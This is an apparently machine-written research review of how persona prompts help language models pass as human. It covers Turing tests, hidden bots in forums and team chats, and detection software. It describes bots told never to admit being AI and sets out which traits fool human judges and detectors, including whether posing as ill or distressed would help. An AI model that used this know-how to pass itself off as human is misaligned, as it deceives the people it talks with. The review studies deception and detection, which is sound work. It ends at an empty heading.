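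The rules also put the real people at a disadvantage. The organisers asked them not to reveal who they were, which made some of them evasive about details that a program with a persona could give freely. In 2014, one judge asked Eugene Goostman its name, and it gave one. About twenty minutes later, the same judge asked a human the same question, and the person claimed not to know. The judge called that person a machine and gave the conversation 20 out of 100 for human likeness.

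### How programs with other personas did

Four other programs took part in 2014 under the same conditions. Warwick and Shah give the share of judges who failed to identify each one as a machine:

| Program | Share of 30 judges |
|---|---|
| Eugene Goostman | 33% |
| Elbot | 27% |
| JFred | 20% |
| Ultra Hal | 13% |
| Cleverbot | 7% |

Elbot, a program with the personality of a robot, joked about being one during the contest, yet it fooled only two fewer judges than Eugene Goostman, the foreign teenager. *The importance of a human viewpoint on computer natural language capabilities* (Warwick and Shah, 2016) describes one judge who took Elbot for a human and the person beside it for a machine. Another judge, a Fellow of the Royal Society, couldn't decide whether Elbot was human, even though it had presented itself as a robot. Perhaps judges thought a human was joking about being a robot. Either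 way, a program evidently didn't need to seem young or foreign to do about as well as Eugene Goostman.

Cleverbot came last even though it reused lines that people had typed in earlier conversations. No judge called it human, and its 7% comes from two judges who were unsure. Human-written lines didn't make it pass as human when they didn't fit the question. RANDOM-PARRY's lines fitted no better, yet half the psychiatrists took them for a patient's. The difference may come from the persona, since paranoia can explain a reply that makes no sense. It may also come from the format, because Cleverbot's judges could ask their own questions and RANDOM-PARRY's readers could not.

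Judges sometimes came up with their own excuses for a program's poor replies. One decided that JFred was a non-native speaker, although it had mentioned no foreign background and several of its replies had little to do with the questions. The organisers had told judges to expect children and non-native speakers among the humans, and the score sheet asked whether anyone they judged human was a native speaker. Judges could therefore explain any program's clumsy replies by attributing them to a non-native speaker, which Eugene Goostman claimed to be.

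These comparisons mix the effect of the persona with the quality of the software. Neither team separated the two by running the same rules and evasions under a different persona, such as an English adult for Eugene Goostman or a patient without paranoia for PARRY.

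## Turing tests of language models with different persona prompts

Researchers can give the same language model different persona prompts and count how often judges take it for human. The makers of PARRY and Eugene Goostman did not make this kind of comparison. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have done so on the largest scale, first with GPT-4 in 2023 and then with stronger models in a test they posted in 2025 and published in 2026.

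### GPT-4 under dozens of prompts

The 2023 test was a two-party game on a public website. Jones and Bergen recruited 1,979 players through social media and analysed 4,730 of their games, including 793 with human witnesses. Each of the 45 bots combined a model (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4), a prompt and a temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The prompts differed in the character's personality, how many mistakes the model should make, and whether they presented the model as a human or as an AI pretending to be one.

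The most successful prompt described someone young and cheeky who had heard about the game on TikTok. The character typed short messages in lower case with poor spelling, swore now and then, knew little, was bad at maths and wasn't really trying to convince anyone. With this prompt, judges thought GPT-4 was human in 49.7% of 855 games. They judged real humans to be human 66% of the time and ELIZA, a 1960s program, 22% of the time. ELIZA therefore did better than GPT-4 with several other prompts, including the one that was judged human 6% of the time.

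If "bot" is the signal, the hit rate against the most successful prompt was 50.3% and the false-alarm rate was 34%:

d' = z(0.503) − z(0.34) = 0.01 − (−0.41) ≈ 0.42

An unbiased judge with that sensitivity would be correct about 58% of the time. The same calculation gives a d' of about 1.2 for ELIZA and 2.0 for the worst GPT-4 prompt, which an unbiased judge would detect 84% of the time.

The d' of 0.42 may be too low. Some human witnesses pretended to be bots for fun, which made real people look more like machines. The human witnesses were also whoever happened to be online, so they were not a matched control for the persona of a cheeky young person who types badly. If judges had thought, say, 80% of such people were human, d' would have been 0.85.

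In three pairs of prompts, Jones and Bergen changed only how many spelling and grammar mistakes they asked GPT-4 to make.

| Character | Fewer mistakes | More mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Sardonic | None: 20% of 90 games | Few: 24% of 90 games |
| Young TikTok user, first version | Some: 12% of 16 games | Many: 39% of 90 games |
| Young TikTok user, second version | Few: 35% of 57 games | Some: 50% of 854 games |

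In all three pairs, the version with more mistakes was judged human more often, but the evidence is weak. The gap for the sardonic character could easily be due to chance, and the 12% is two games out of 16. The gaps for the two TikTok characters are of borderline statistical significance, and the way Jones and Bergen distributed the games makes those gaps harder to trust.

Jones and Bergen were looking for a prompt that worked, so they used an algorithm that gave more games to bots that had done well so far. Before each game, it drew a random score for every bot from a range based on that bot's wins and losses, and the bot with the highest score played. A prompt that lost its first few games through bad luck had little chance to recover, so some of the rates in the "fewer mistakes" column may be too low. They also released the bots in batches and improved the timing of their replies during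 the study, while regular players were getting better at spotting them.

Temperature, a setting unrelated to the persona, seemed to matter just as much. Lowering it from 1 to 0.7 coincided with a drop in the most successful prompt's success rate from 50% to 30%, but the sardonic character's rate barely changed. Either GPT-4's success depended on fine technical details, or differences of this size arise too easily by chance in such small samples.

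Sloppier writing didn't always work better. The most successful prompt was a light revision of the runner-up that made the character less informal. Judges caught some bots because they wrote too correctly, and others because their slang sounded forced or their mistakes looked unconvincing. Still, judges who mistook a bot for a human often gave its informal tone as the reason. Judges who correctly recognised a person rarely mentioned informality and were more likely to mention that the person had a plausible life story.

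### A 19-year-old persona against none

Jones and Bergen's later test was better controlled. They registered their hypotheses in advance, switched to the three-party format and ran 1,023 five-minute games with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B each played with and without a persona. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) includes part of the persona prompt, which describes a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, knows little about most things and makes little effort to convince anyone.

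| Witness | Win rate, students | Win rate, online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2% | 75.5% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 without | 27.7% | 42.1% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45.4% | 64.7% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without | 26.4% | 47.1% | 38% |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 16.7% | 25.4% | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Allowing for sampling error, it added between 28 and 47 percentage points to GPT-4.5's win rate and between 7 and 29 to LLaMa's. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA.

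In a side-by-side test, d' is √2 times the z value of the judges' accuracy. Judges were right 64% of the time against GPT-4.5 without the persona (d' of about 0.5) and 27% of the time with it (d' of about −0.9). A negative d' means that judges perceived a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it, so they would have been right 73% of the time if they had reversed every verdict.

The 73% win rate helps narrow down why the persona worked. If it had only excused errors, or if judges hadn't known how such people write, judges would at worst have been guessing, and the bot would have won at most half the time. To win 73% of the time, the bot had to seem more human than the real person beside it, so judges must have had mistaken ideas about how bots or people behave. The persona must therefore have worked at least partly by hiding competence that judges expected from a bot, or by differing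 in some other way from what they expected of AI. Jones and Bergen similarly suggest that a bot can beat real people by matching what judges expect of humans and defying what they expect of AI.

The human witnesses in the student games were close to the persona's age, so they serve as a rough matched control for its youth. The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 41 points among students and 33 among online workers, and LLaMa's by 19 and 18. These differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance, but they give no sign that the persona helped less among students, as it should have if it worked because people don't know how 19-year-olds write. Students were better at detecting every bot, including ELIZA.

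Jones and Bergen chose this persona because it did best in a pilot with five prompts and seven models. The main games were new, so that choice didn't inflate the 73%, but the test compares only one hand-picked persona with none. The persona prompt added an age, a temperament, interests, slang and an indifferent attitude all at once, so the test shows that a persona can matter a great deal, but not which of these traits were responsible.

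### What judges asked, and which questions worked

Judges mostly tested whether a witness could hold a friendly, personal conversation. Besides making small talk, they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of the games. They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%.

Questions about human experience seem to have lost their value between the two tests. In 2023, judges who tested a witness's humour or human experiences were among the most accurate. In the later test, asking about human experiences or the weather was among the least effective strategies. Jones and Bergen point out that models have learned from a lot of text about experiences such as being in love. This could help a persona in distress, because a sympathetic judge will naturally ask how the witness feels, and models now answer such questions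 well.

Judges most often cited linguistic style (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%) as reasons for their verdicts, but they were most accurate when they considered how directly a witness handled questions or noticed a lack of knowledge. Ignorance was still a useful sign that a witness was human, so the bots had apparently not fully learned to imitate it. However, this finding covers all the bots, including those not instructed to seem ignorant.

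Student judges asked more logic and maths questions, while online workers asked more about emotions and more often tried to get a witness to say something taboo. The students were more accurate than the online workers with all but one of the strategies, so their choice of questions doesn't fully explain their better results.

### Traces that the persona left behind

Detection software can still find signs of a machine in conversations that fooled people. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could tell which witness was human in 557 pairs of conversations from these games.

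| Judge | Correct, no persona | Correct, with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Original human judges | 69% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |

GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, did about equally well with and without the persona and was right 89% of the time overall. But it was right about only 59% of the pairs with ELIZA, while both language models identified ELIZA every time.

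The persona therefore changed what the bot seemed to be without removing the statistical traces of a language model. A simple classifier that used only word frequencies did no better than chance, so those traces go beyond the choice of slang. The persona also misled Claude and GPT-5.5, so pity or politeness is unlikely to explain all of its effect, although these models had to rely on the questions human judges had asked. Hager and colleagues caution that the judging models were newer than the bots and may have seen similar output in training. They also list the personas' lack of variety as a limitation, so GPTZero might do worse with a character who writes differently.

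### Longer games and a newer model

To test whether five minutes was too short for judges to find the flaws in a persona, Jones and Bergen ran 396 further 15-minute games with 205 online workers. Judges exchanged a median of 22 messages with each witness. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it, with the same 19-year-old persona.

GPT-5 won 59% of its 150 games, which is barely distinguishable from chance after correction for multiple comparisons. LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA 17%. GPT-5's rate is well below the 76% that GPT-4.5 achieved among online workers, but the model and the game length both changed, so it is unclear which caused the difference.

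LLaMa allows a cleaner comparison because it had the same persona in both tests and its judges came from the same pool of workers. Its win rate fell from 65% in five-minute games to 56% in 15-minute ones, a drop that could be chance. Within the five-minute tests, judges did better against LLaMa in longer games, but in the 15-minute test the number of messages made no difference. Extra time might help judges a little, but it clearly didn't expose the persona, as it should have if the bot had relied mainly on excuses that become less convincing over time.

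The replication doesn't show how much the persona contributed to GPT-5's result, because Jones and Bergen didn't test GPT-5 without it. Newer models may need a persona less to pass as human. In the written-answer experiments by Zhao and colleagues, judges' d' fell from 1.36 against GPT-4 to 0.77 against GPT-5 when they had to pick out the AI's answer, and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they had to pick out the human's. Length was the most telling feature of GPT-4's answers, but it mattered much less for GPT-5's. A persona who writes only a few words at a time would have hidden that feature, which may be one reason terse personas did so well with earlier models.

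### A persona that the model wrote for itself

When the 2026 paper came out, Bergen said that models could seem human but might not be able to work out what that required. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, he attributed the persona's success to the models making humanlike mistakes once people had told them how to behave. By the time of the Finnish test, a model could write a suitable persona on its own.

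Segersven and Henttonen described their experiment to ChatGPT and asked it for a prompt that would help a language model pass as human. The resulting persona was a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who chatted casually, left some sentences unfinished, forgot details, dodged some questions and was sometimes unsure or sarcastic. ChatGPT may have based this character partly on earlier Turing-test prompts in its training data. GPT-5.2 then used the prompt in 36 games in Finnish.

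Each participant was both a judge and a respondent at the same time. Judges sent a written question to another participant and to GPT-5.2, saw both answers together and guessed which was the human's. They did this at least three times before giving a final verdict. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that the judges would beat chance, partly because models learn from far less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from written Finnish.

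The prediction was wrong. Of the final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were excluded because the judges were too uncertain. Accuracy was 52%, but with so few games the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 67%. The judges' d' may therefore have been as high as 0.6, so this is weaker evidence that people can't detect the model than "passed the Turing test" suggests.

Segersven and Henttonen scored each kind of reasoning the judges used from −1 (every judgement wrong) to 1 (every judgement right). Reasoning based on language scored −0.35, compared with 0.14 for reasoning about memories, feelings and tastes and 0.29 for reasoning based on knowledge of language models. Colloquial language was an especially poor clue, with 15 wrong judgements out of 23. Language had been the most reliable clue in earlier games of this type, where the impostors were people.

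In one exchange, a judge asked the witnesses what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves. GPT-5.2 advised worrying less about other people's opinions and doing what you enjoy, and it wrote in colloquial Finnish. The human used more standard Finnish and advised taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge picked GPT-5.2 as the human because of a missing comma and a colloquial verb form, although the human's advice was much more specific.

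Examples like this count against Jones and Bergen's claim that models can't win a three-party test through superficial tricks alone. They reason that a winner has to seem more human than at least half of the people it faces. But if judges treat casual writing as proof that the writer is human, and the real humans happen to write more carefully, a model can win through casual writing alone.

In the Finnish study, the researchers also told GPT-5.2 roughly how long the human's answer was, so length could not reveal which answer was the model's. They did not test GPT-5.2 without a persona, so it is unclear whether it needed one.

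### Changing only the character's temperament

A smaller test varied how agreeable the character was and kept most of the persona fixed. León-Domínguez, Flores-Flores and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Driven Agents with Prompts Designed for High Agreeableness*, adapted the runner-up prompt from Jones and Bergen's 2023 test to Mexican Spanish, adding local slang and a comfortable upbringing in Monterrey. They made three versions with different settings for traits such as kindness, trust and rudeness. All three ran on GPT-4o, and 102 students chatted with each for five minutes.

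Judges took the disagreeable character for human 52% of the time, the neutral one 57% and the agreeable one 64%. These differences are not statistically significant (p = 0.23), despite the paper's title. When asked to choose which of the three seemed most human, 49 students chose the agreeable character, 30 the disagreeable one and 23 the neutral one. The agreeable character's lead here is significant, but if warmth explained this lead, the neutral character should also have ranked ahead of the disagreeable one.

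There were no human witnesses, so d' can't be calculated, and we don't know whether these judges would have accepted nearly anyone as human. Some of their explanations, such as feeling that the character understood their feelings, support the idea that warmth helps. Others were about slang, typing errors and the timing of replies. A researcher retyped every reply, which may have made the timing more convincing for all three characters.

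The 12-point gap between the kindest and the coldest character is much smaller than the 37 points GPT-4.5 gained from having a persona at all. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the young, casual style that all three characters shared probably did more to make them convincing than their temperament did.

### What the successful personas have in common

The three most thoroughly tested characters are remarkably alike, even though GPT-5.2 wrote one of them itself.

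| | GPT-4, 2023 | GPT-4.5, LLaMa and GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 in Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Young | 19 | 18 to 35 |
| Writing | Very short, lower case, misspelled | Casual, with slang | Short, colloquial, sometimes unfinished |
| Knowledge | Little, and bad at maths | Limited | Patchy, with a poor memory |
| Attitude | Cheeky, not trying to convince | Introverted, not trying to convince | Aims to seem ordinary, not clever or helpful |
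| Illness, distress or trouble with the language | None | None | None |

All of these traits contrast with the long, correct and helpful answers that an AI assistant usually writes on any subject. The characters are ignorant in the way an ordinary young adult with no interest in the question would be. None of them is a child or asks for sympathy or patience.

Youth is the only trait these personas share with the vulnerable-seeming ones, and it is unclear how much it helped them pass as human. They also used slang, wrote briefly and seemed indifferent, all of which a 50-year-old could do too. Youth may have made those habits more believable, but none of these tests gave the same writing style to an older character.

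The 2023 games don't show whether bots are harder to detect when they pose as second-language English speakers. Jones and Bergen gave each bot a city, chosen partly by where the site's visitors came from, and a list of languages that always included English. Some bots therefore probably claimed to live in places where most people have another first language. But the researchers didn't ask those bots to struggle with English, and they didn't report results by city, which could have provided some evidence.

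Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between a persona and no persona on a model newer than GPT-4.5. In a study from later in 2026, Wellyanto and colleagues tested whether a machine can impersonate a particular individual, not which kind of persona is hardest to detect. The benefit of a hand-written persona may well have shrunk since Jones and Bergen's test, because a model that can write itself a convincing persona on request might also adopt one when told only to seem human.

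In five-minute games, GPT-4.5 was judged to be the human 73% of the time when it played a careless young adult, without claiming to be ill, upset or foreign. For now, a vulnerable-seeming persona would have to exceed that rate to count as harder to detect.

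## Experiments with disguised bots in online discussions and teams

Since 2024, several research teams have hidden language models in online forums and team chats, then asked the human members whom they took for a machine. In a Turing test, judges know that a machine is present and question their partners to expose it. People in a group discussion are busy with the topic and may not think to look for a bot, which is only one of several participants.

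How much a persona helps a bot avoid detection depends on the setting. A persona that evokes pity can deter people from questioning the bot, but that only helps if they would otherwise ask questions. Excuses for odd answers matter less when a bot posts only a few short comments, though others then also have little chance to notice its persona.

### Ten personas on a private social network

Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024) ran the only one of these experiments with a child among its personas, *LLMs Among Us*. It dates from early 2024, and its models are long out of date. They used a private server running Mastodon, a social network similar to Twitter. They wrote ten personas and gave each one to GPT-4, Llama 2 Chat and Claude 2, which made 30 bots. Most of the personas imitated fake accounts that had once spread political messages. The bots and a group of students commented on world news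 and replied to each other in three four-day rounds. Accounts had numbered usernames and no photos or biographies, so a persona showed only in its posts, which could be up to 280 characters long.

The students knew that some accounts were bots, but not how many. After each round, they went through a list of half the accounts and ticked every one they thought was a bot. In all, 26 people filled in 36 surveys, and 42% of their identifications were correct.

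Students in the University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us* had some ability to tell bots from humans but were very reluctant to accuse anyone. The paper reported that they "got it wrong" 58% of the time, which sounds worse than guessing, but the lists they judged contained far more bots than people. The published rates fit lists of about 15 bots and 6 humans, so a student who ticked nobody as a bot would have been right 29% of the time, and one who ticked everybody 71%. The students ticked only about 23% of the bots and 9% of the humans, which gives a sensitivity (d') of about 0.6 and a response bias (c) of about 1.0.

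### Persona mattered more than model

Radivojevic and colleagues compared the bots by their F1 scores, which combine two rates:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of ticked accounts that really were bots. Recall is the share of bots that the students ticked, which is the same as the hit rate. For GPT-4, precision was 68% and recall 23%, so F1 was 34%. The other two models scored 31% and 36%. The personas differed much more:

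| Persona | Manner | F1 (higher = more detected) |
|---|---|---|
| Influencer who rallies young voters | Humorous, optimistic, even-tempered | 59% |
| 7-year-old girl in wartime Syria | Sophisticated, almost scripted diary | Between 13% and 59% |
| 35-year-old freelance journalist | Organised, jokes about celebrities and punctuation | 13% |
| Young woman concerned with environmental politics | Organised, assertive, sometimes aggressive | 13% |

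If nearly every account the students flagged was a bot, they caught about 42% of the influencer bots but only about 7% of the journalist and environmentalist bots. Each persona's score is based on roughly 54 judgments of its bots. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, even between the highest and lowest of ten personas, although only three bots played each persona.

Radivojevic and colleagues show the score for the persona of a small girl describing air strikes and hunger only in a chart. Other personas had the highest and lowest scores, so hers must lie between them, and she was not the hardest to detect. The two hardest were organised, opinionated women.

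However, the girl is a poor test of whether posing as a child makes a bot harder to detect. Radivojevic and colleagues modelled her on the Twitter account of Bana al-Abed, a child in Aleppo whose mother managed the account, but they asked for professional-sounding prose. Such prose should give the bot away to readers who notice the girl's age, but a reader who saw only a few comments from a numbered account may never have realised that the writer was supposed to be seven.

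Radivojevic and colleagues suggest that personas good at spreading misinformation are also good at passing as human, because the two least detected personas were based on influential accounts. The influencer persona counts against this, since it was based on the invented spokesmen whom Donald Trump used to exaggerate his wealth and who got him onto the Forbes rich list. A simpler explanation is that a language model writes more in its usual style when it plays an upbeat, balanced character than when it plays an assertive one. The students said they had looked for rigid, repetitive replies with perfect grammar, too many emojis and hashtags, and odd analogies.

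None of these scores has a matched human control. The human participants received the same persona prompts as the bots, so the people playing a Syrian seven-year-old, for example, were university students.

F1 also depends on the ratio of bots to humans. With a hit rate of 23% and a false-alarm rate of 9%, F1 is 36% for 15 bots and 6 humans, but it would fall to 22% with ten humans for every bot. Each persona's score also included the humans who played it, so a persona could get a low score partly because students mistook its human actors for bots.

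### Supportive and contrarian teammates

A larger experiment gave participants no such warning. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, recruited 905 people online and placed them in 572 teams of three. Some teams were entirely human, and others included one or two AI agents. Everyone appeared under the name Kevin, Stuart or Bob. The teams chatted for ten minutes about which supplies to save after a crash in the snow, whom a self-driving car should protect, or the plot of a film. Participants thought they were working with other people. The researchers waited until the end to ask whether each teammate was human or AI, with "not sure" as a third option.

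Each agent had either a supportive temperament, praising ideas and looking for agreement, or a contrarian one, raising doubts and objections. Their instructions were to write casually, make occasional mistakes, correct themselves and never admit to being AI. Each agent checked the chat about every 25 seconds and spoke roughly half the time, so it did not answer with machine-like regularity.

Participants identified 31% of the AI teammates as AI, but they also mistook 28% of the human teammates for AI. Neither the task nor the team's make-up, including the agents' temperament, significantly affected how often they recognised an AI teammate.

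In their 2026 paper, Yan and colleagues report nearly identical rates, 32% and 28%, for 786 participants. The two papers almost certainly describe the same experiment and should count as one piece of evidence. Their tasks, names and timing rules match, and their results from a 15-person pilot study are the same to two decimal places. The later paper also gives its enrolment as 905, which is the earlier paper's final sample. It leaves out teams that had one agent of each temperament, which would explain most of the difference in participant numbers.

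The 2026 paper also reports signal detection results. Overall d' was 0.12, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. In teams of two humans and one agent, d' was 0.02 for contrarian agents and −0.07 for supportive ones, each with a margin of error of about 0.3. With around 340 verdicts on each kind of agent, the experiment could have missed a difference of several percentage points between their detection rates. It was very unlikely to miss one as large as the 37 points that GPT-4.5 gained from its persona in Jones and Bergen's test.

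People did notice the agents' temperaments. On a seven-point scale, they rated contrarian agents 4.3 for conflict and supportive ones 2.5, and they trusted the supportive ones more. Contrarian agents also made teammates feel less safe speaking up. A persona can therefore change how a group feels and behaves without making the agent easier or harder to recognise as a machine.

Both kinds of agent wrote in the same casual, slightly flawed way, as did the kind, neutral and rude characters in the Mexican experiment by León-Domínguez and colleagues. Temperament made little difference to detection there either. Writing style may mostly explain the detection results in both studies, but neither tested this by including an agent that wrote like an ordinary AI assistant.

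Software that analysed the language and timing of messages identified the agent in 95% of the mixed teams, compared with a third expected from guessing, so the chats contained plenty of evidence that participants missed. Yan and colleagues think participants failed because they relied on the wrong signs, such as fast replies. Participants probably also lacked suspicion, because they weren't told about AI until after the chat, when they could no longer ask anything.

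### Discussions in which everyone expects AI

Warning people that AI agents may be present doesn't necessarily help them spot the agents. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026), 221 American students discussed Thanksgiving in nine online threads over four days in November 2026. Three threads had no AI, three had generic agents, and three had agents with personas. The consent form told all the students that AI agents might take part, but the agents' comments were not labeled in the threads.

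Afterwards, 61% of the students in threads without AI believed that a participant was an AI, compared with 66% in threads with generic agents and 64% in threads with persona-based ones. The presence of agents therefore barely increased students' suspicion. Treating the presence of an AI as the signal gives a d' of about 0.1 for both kinds of agent.

These figures are rough. Each condition had about 70 completed questionnaires, so a true difference of 15 or 20 points could have gone unnoticed. The question also covered the whole thread, so a student who wrongly suspected a classmate was still counted as correct if a bot was present.

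Persona-based agents used "I" or "my" in 94% of their comments and shared holiday experiences as if they were their own. Generic agents used those words in only 7% of their comments and tended to ask other people questions instead. The students were almost equally suspicious of threads with either kind of agent. Invented memories might have been expected to make a bot much harder to spot, since judges in Jones and Bergen's 2023 test who correctly recognised a person often mentioned a plausible life story. Perhaps the question wasn't sensitive enough to show the difference, or perhaps people reading a friendly thread don't much care whether commenters have personal lives.

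Chakraborty and colleagues built their personas by combining the writing habits of real Reddit users with an age group and a gender. One of the 17 writing styles was emotional venting, so some agents may have sounded distressed. But the researchers report suspicion only for whole conditions, so the effect of the venting style is unknown.

They also tested the personas in simulated Reddit threads. Adding a persona cut the average AI comment from 79 words to 36, close to the 34 of real users, and raised the number of first-person words to a human level. It did much less to match real users' tone. By the researchers' automatic measures, the agents' comments remained more positive than real users' comments and were about a third as toxic.

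### Tone as a giveaway

Readers who are good at recognising AI seem to notice this pleasantness. In *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), 203 people compared real Reddit conversations with generated ones about the same post and tried to pick the real one. They were wrong 39% of the time (a d' of about 0.4). Among the 58 who were right in at least 80% of their comparisons, about half said tone had helped them, because the AI conversations lacked sarcasm, irony or humour. Others mentioned formality, excessive politeness, or commenters who agreed with each other too much.

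Bouleimen and colleagues gave the models no personas and told them only to behave like Reddit users. Participants mistook Llama 3's conversations for human ones 44% of the time and GPT-4o's 34% of the time. On the Mastodon server, where every bot had a persona, the models hardly differed. A persona may partly replace the default style that distinguishes one model from another, although the two experiments used different models and tasks.

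Emotion matters to less skilled readers too. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024) showed posts from the Mastodon experiment to 1,095 people who had not taken part. These readers explained their choices by mentioning feelings and whether a post sounded personal, as well as grammar, formality and emojis.

Their accuracy was again 42%, which Radivojevic and colleagues describe as surprisingly close to the first result. The match means little, because accuracy depends heavily on the proportion of bots and on how many posts people tick. The published error rates imply that these readers were at best marginally better than chance, whatever the proportion of bots. The students on the server had done somewhat better, perhaps because they had watched the same accounts for days. The survey doesn't compare personas,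 so it gives no evidence of how convincing the Syrian girl was.

### Would a vulnerable persona help a bot in a group?

Where nobody expects a bot, a vulnerable persona can do little to make one harder to detect. Yan and colleagues' participants could barely tell agents posing as ordinary, healthy adults from people, so illness or distress could hardly make them worse at it. Sympathy could still make them less willing to call a teammate AI, even though the bot would be no harder to tell from a real person in the same condition. If d' stayed at 0.12 and sympathy raised c from its observed value of about 0.5 to 1.0, the share of AI teammates they called AI would fall from 32% to 17%. The share of humans they wrongly called AI would fall from 28% to about 14%, assuming those humans seemed just as vulnerable.

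Distress may help a persona avoid detection in a discussion, because the readers who were best at recognising AI looked for politeness, agreement and mildness, and a frightened or bitter character needn't show any of these. But a combative healthy adult lacks them too, and the assertive environmentalist was one of the two hardest personas to detect on the Mastodon server.

Posing as someone vulnerable may also make it harder for a bot to stay in the background, where it is less likely to be questioned. In Chakraborty and colleagues' study, students replied to only 24% of the comments from persona-based agents, so most of what those agents wrote went unchallenged. A bot that tells a group it is seriously ill or in danger is likely to get questions and offers of help, and it then has to keep up its story with several people at once.

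A group also has more readers who might know the condition first-hand. Suppose one reader in twenty knows enough about an illness to recognise a false account of it. The chance that a bot meets at least one such reader is 5% in a private chat and 72% in a thread with 25 readers. That reader may say nothing, though, and people who skim a comment may not apply what they know.

None of the experiments tested these effects directly. Apart from the Syrian girl, no persona in them is known to have been a child, ill, disabled or struggling with the language. In a covert experiment on Reddit, bots claimed painful personal histories, but the researchers were measuring persuasion and didn't ask readers to tell bots from people.

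## Studies of single traits: language errors, distress, impairment and age

Some studies vary a single feature, such as spelling mistakes or a sad voice, rather than a whole persona, and measure how it affects people's judgements. Most use finished texts or recordings, so judges can't ask questions. In some, judges rate related qualities, such as how clear or lifelike a voice sounds, but aren't asked whether it belongs to a person or a machine.

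### Mistakes in written English

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) found that some readers take grammar mistakes as a sign of a human writer, while others take them as a sign of a bad machine. In the study, 4,600 people judged whether a person or a language model had written self-descriptions like those on job, dating and holiday-rental sites. The 7,600 texts were a mix of human writing and output from models of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era. In the three main experiments, readers were right only 50% to 52% of the time, and neither payment for correct answers nor immediate feedback helped much.

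Readers were 5% more likely to call a text AI-generated if it had grammatical problems, although such texts were 15% less likely to be AI-generated. A separate group of readers found such problems in 19.6% of the human texts and 14.8% of the generated ones. That gives a likelihood ratio of 0.148 ÷ 0.196 ≈ 0.76, so even a judge who interpreted a mistake correctly would have learned little from it. Starting from even odds, the judge should lower the chance that the text was AI-generated to 43%.

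Nonsense and repetition were better clues. A rule that called a text AI-generated if someone in the separate group had found it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time. The judges used these clues too, but lost the benefit by also relying on bad ones. For example, they took first-person writing and mentions of family as signs of a human author, although neither reliably distinguished human from generated texts.

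Jakesch and colleagues then used their findings about readers' preferences to select generated texts that should seem especially human. New readers judged 65.7% of these to be human-written, but only 51.7% of the texts people had written. With "machine" as the signal, d' = z(0.343) − z(0.483) ≈ −0.36, so the generated texts seemed more human than the real ones. These were ordinary online profiles, which suggests that a bot can exploit readers' faulty rules for spotting machines without seeming vulnerable.

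Later models could do some of this tailoring without help. In *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models*, Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues (2024) asked people and GPT-4 to write advice to a friend with relationship problems. If one text of each kind were compared, readers would on average have rated the human's as more human 83% of the time (a d' of about 1.35). When the instructions also asked both to come across as human, that fell to 62% (a d' of about 0.43), because GPT-4's texts seemed much more human and the people's hardly changed. Each rating was an average from three or four readers, so a single reader would have done worse in both cases.

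Practice with AI writing can help people detect it much better when there is plenty of text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), non-experts did about as well as chance at telling AI-written articles from human ones, while five people who often used language models were highly accurate. According to *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), the five made one error on 300 articles. Frequent chatbot users had no consistent advantage in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, perhaps because a five-minute chat contains far less writing than an article. The articles weren't written in a persona, so it's unclear whether the five experts would recognise a bot imitating a struggling learner.

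Most people seem to rely on contradictory rules to spot AI writing. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, surveyed 74 high-school and university students in Vermont. Over 90% thought they could at least sometimes tell when AI had written something. Some listed grammar mistakes as a sign of AI, some listed a lack of mistakes, and one student described AI writing as both extremely formal in its grammar and full of grammatical errors. The survey didn't test whether the students were right.

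Morgenstern and colleagues argue that people become suspicious when writing doesn't fit its context. The students often called AI writing "too" detailed or "overly" formal, and one complained of grammar "you do not need for texting someone". What fits depends on the persona, so flawless grammar should look odd from a language learner and clumsy grammar from a lawyer. If that is right, mistakes should help a bot pass as human only when its character would make them. These studies don't test that prediction, because none varied what readers knew about the writer's first language.

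### Typing errors in chat

GPT-4 passed the 2023 Turing test more often when its prompt asked for more mistakes. However, *Beyond Words* (2025), which examines humanlike typing in chatbots, reports that most earlier studies found typos made a chatbot seem less human. Those studies often concerned customer service, where people expect polished messages and may blame a typo on poor software, whereas players in an online game with strangers expect sloppy typing.

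*Imperfectly Human*, a series of experiments with 3,399 participants, found that writers seemed more human when they made a typo and then corrected it than when they left it uncorrected or made no typo. A correction suggests that somebody is rereading what they typed.

This trick would suit a hurried adult persona better than a language learner. Learners can correct typos, but they are unaware of many of their mistakes. A bot that wrote "Where do you came from" and fixed the verb a moment later would reveal that it knew the right form.

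### Detection software and non-native writers

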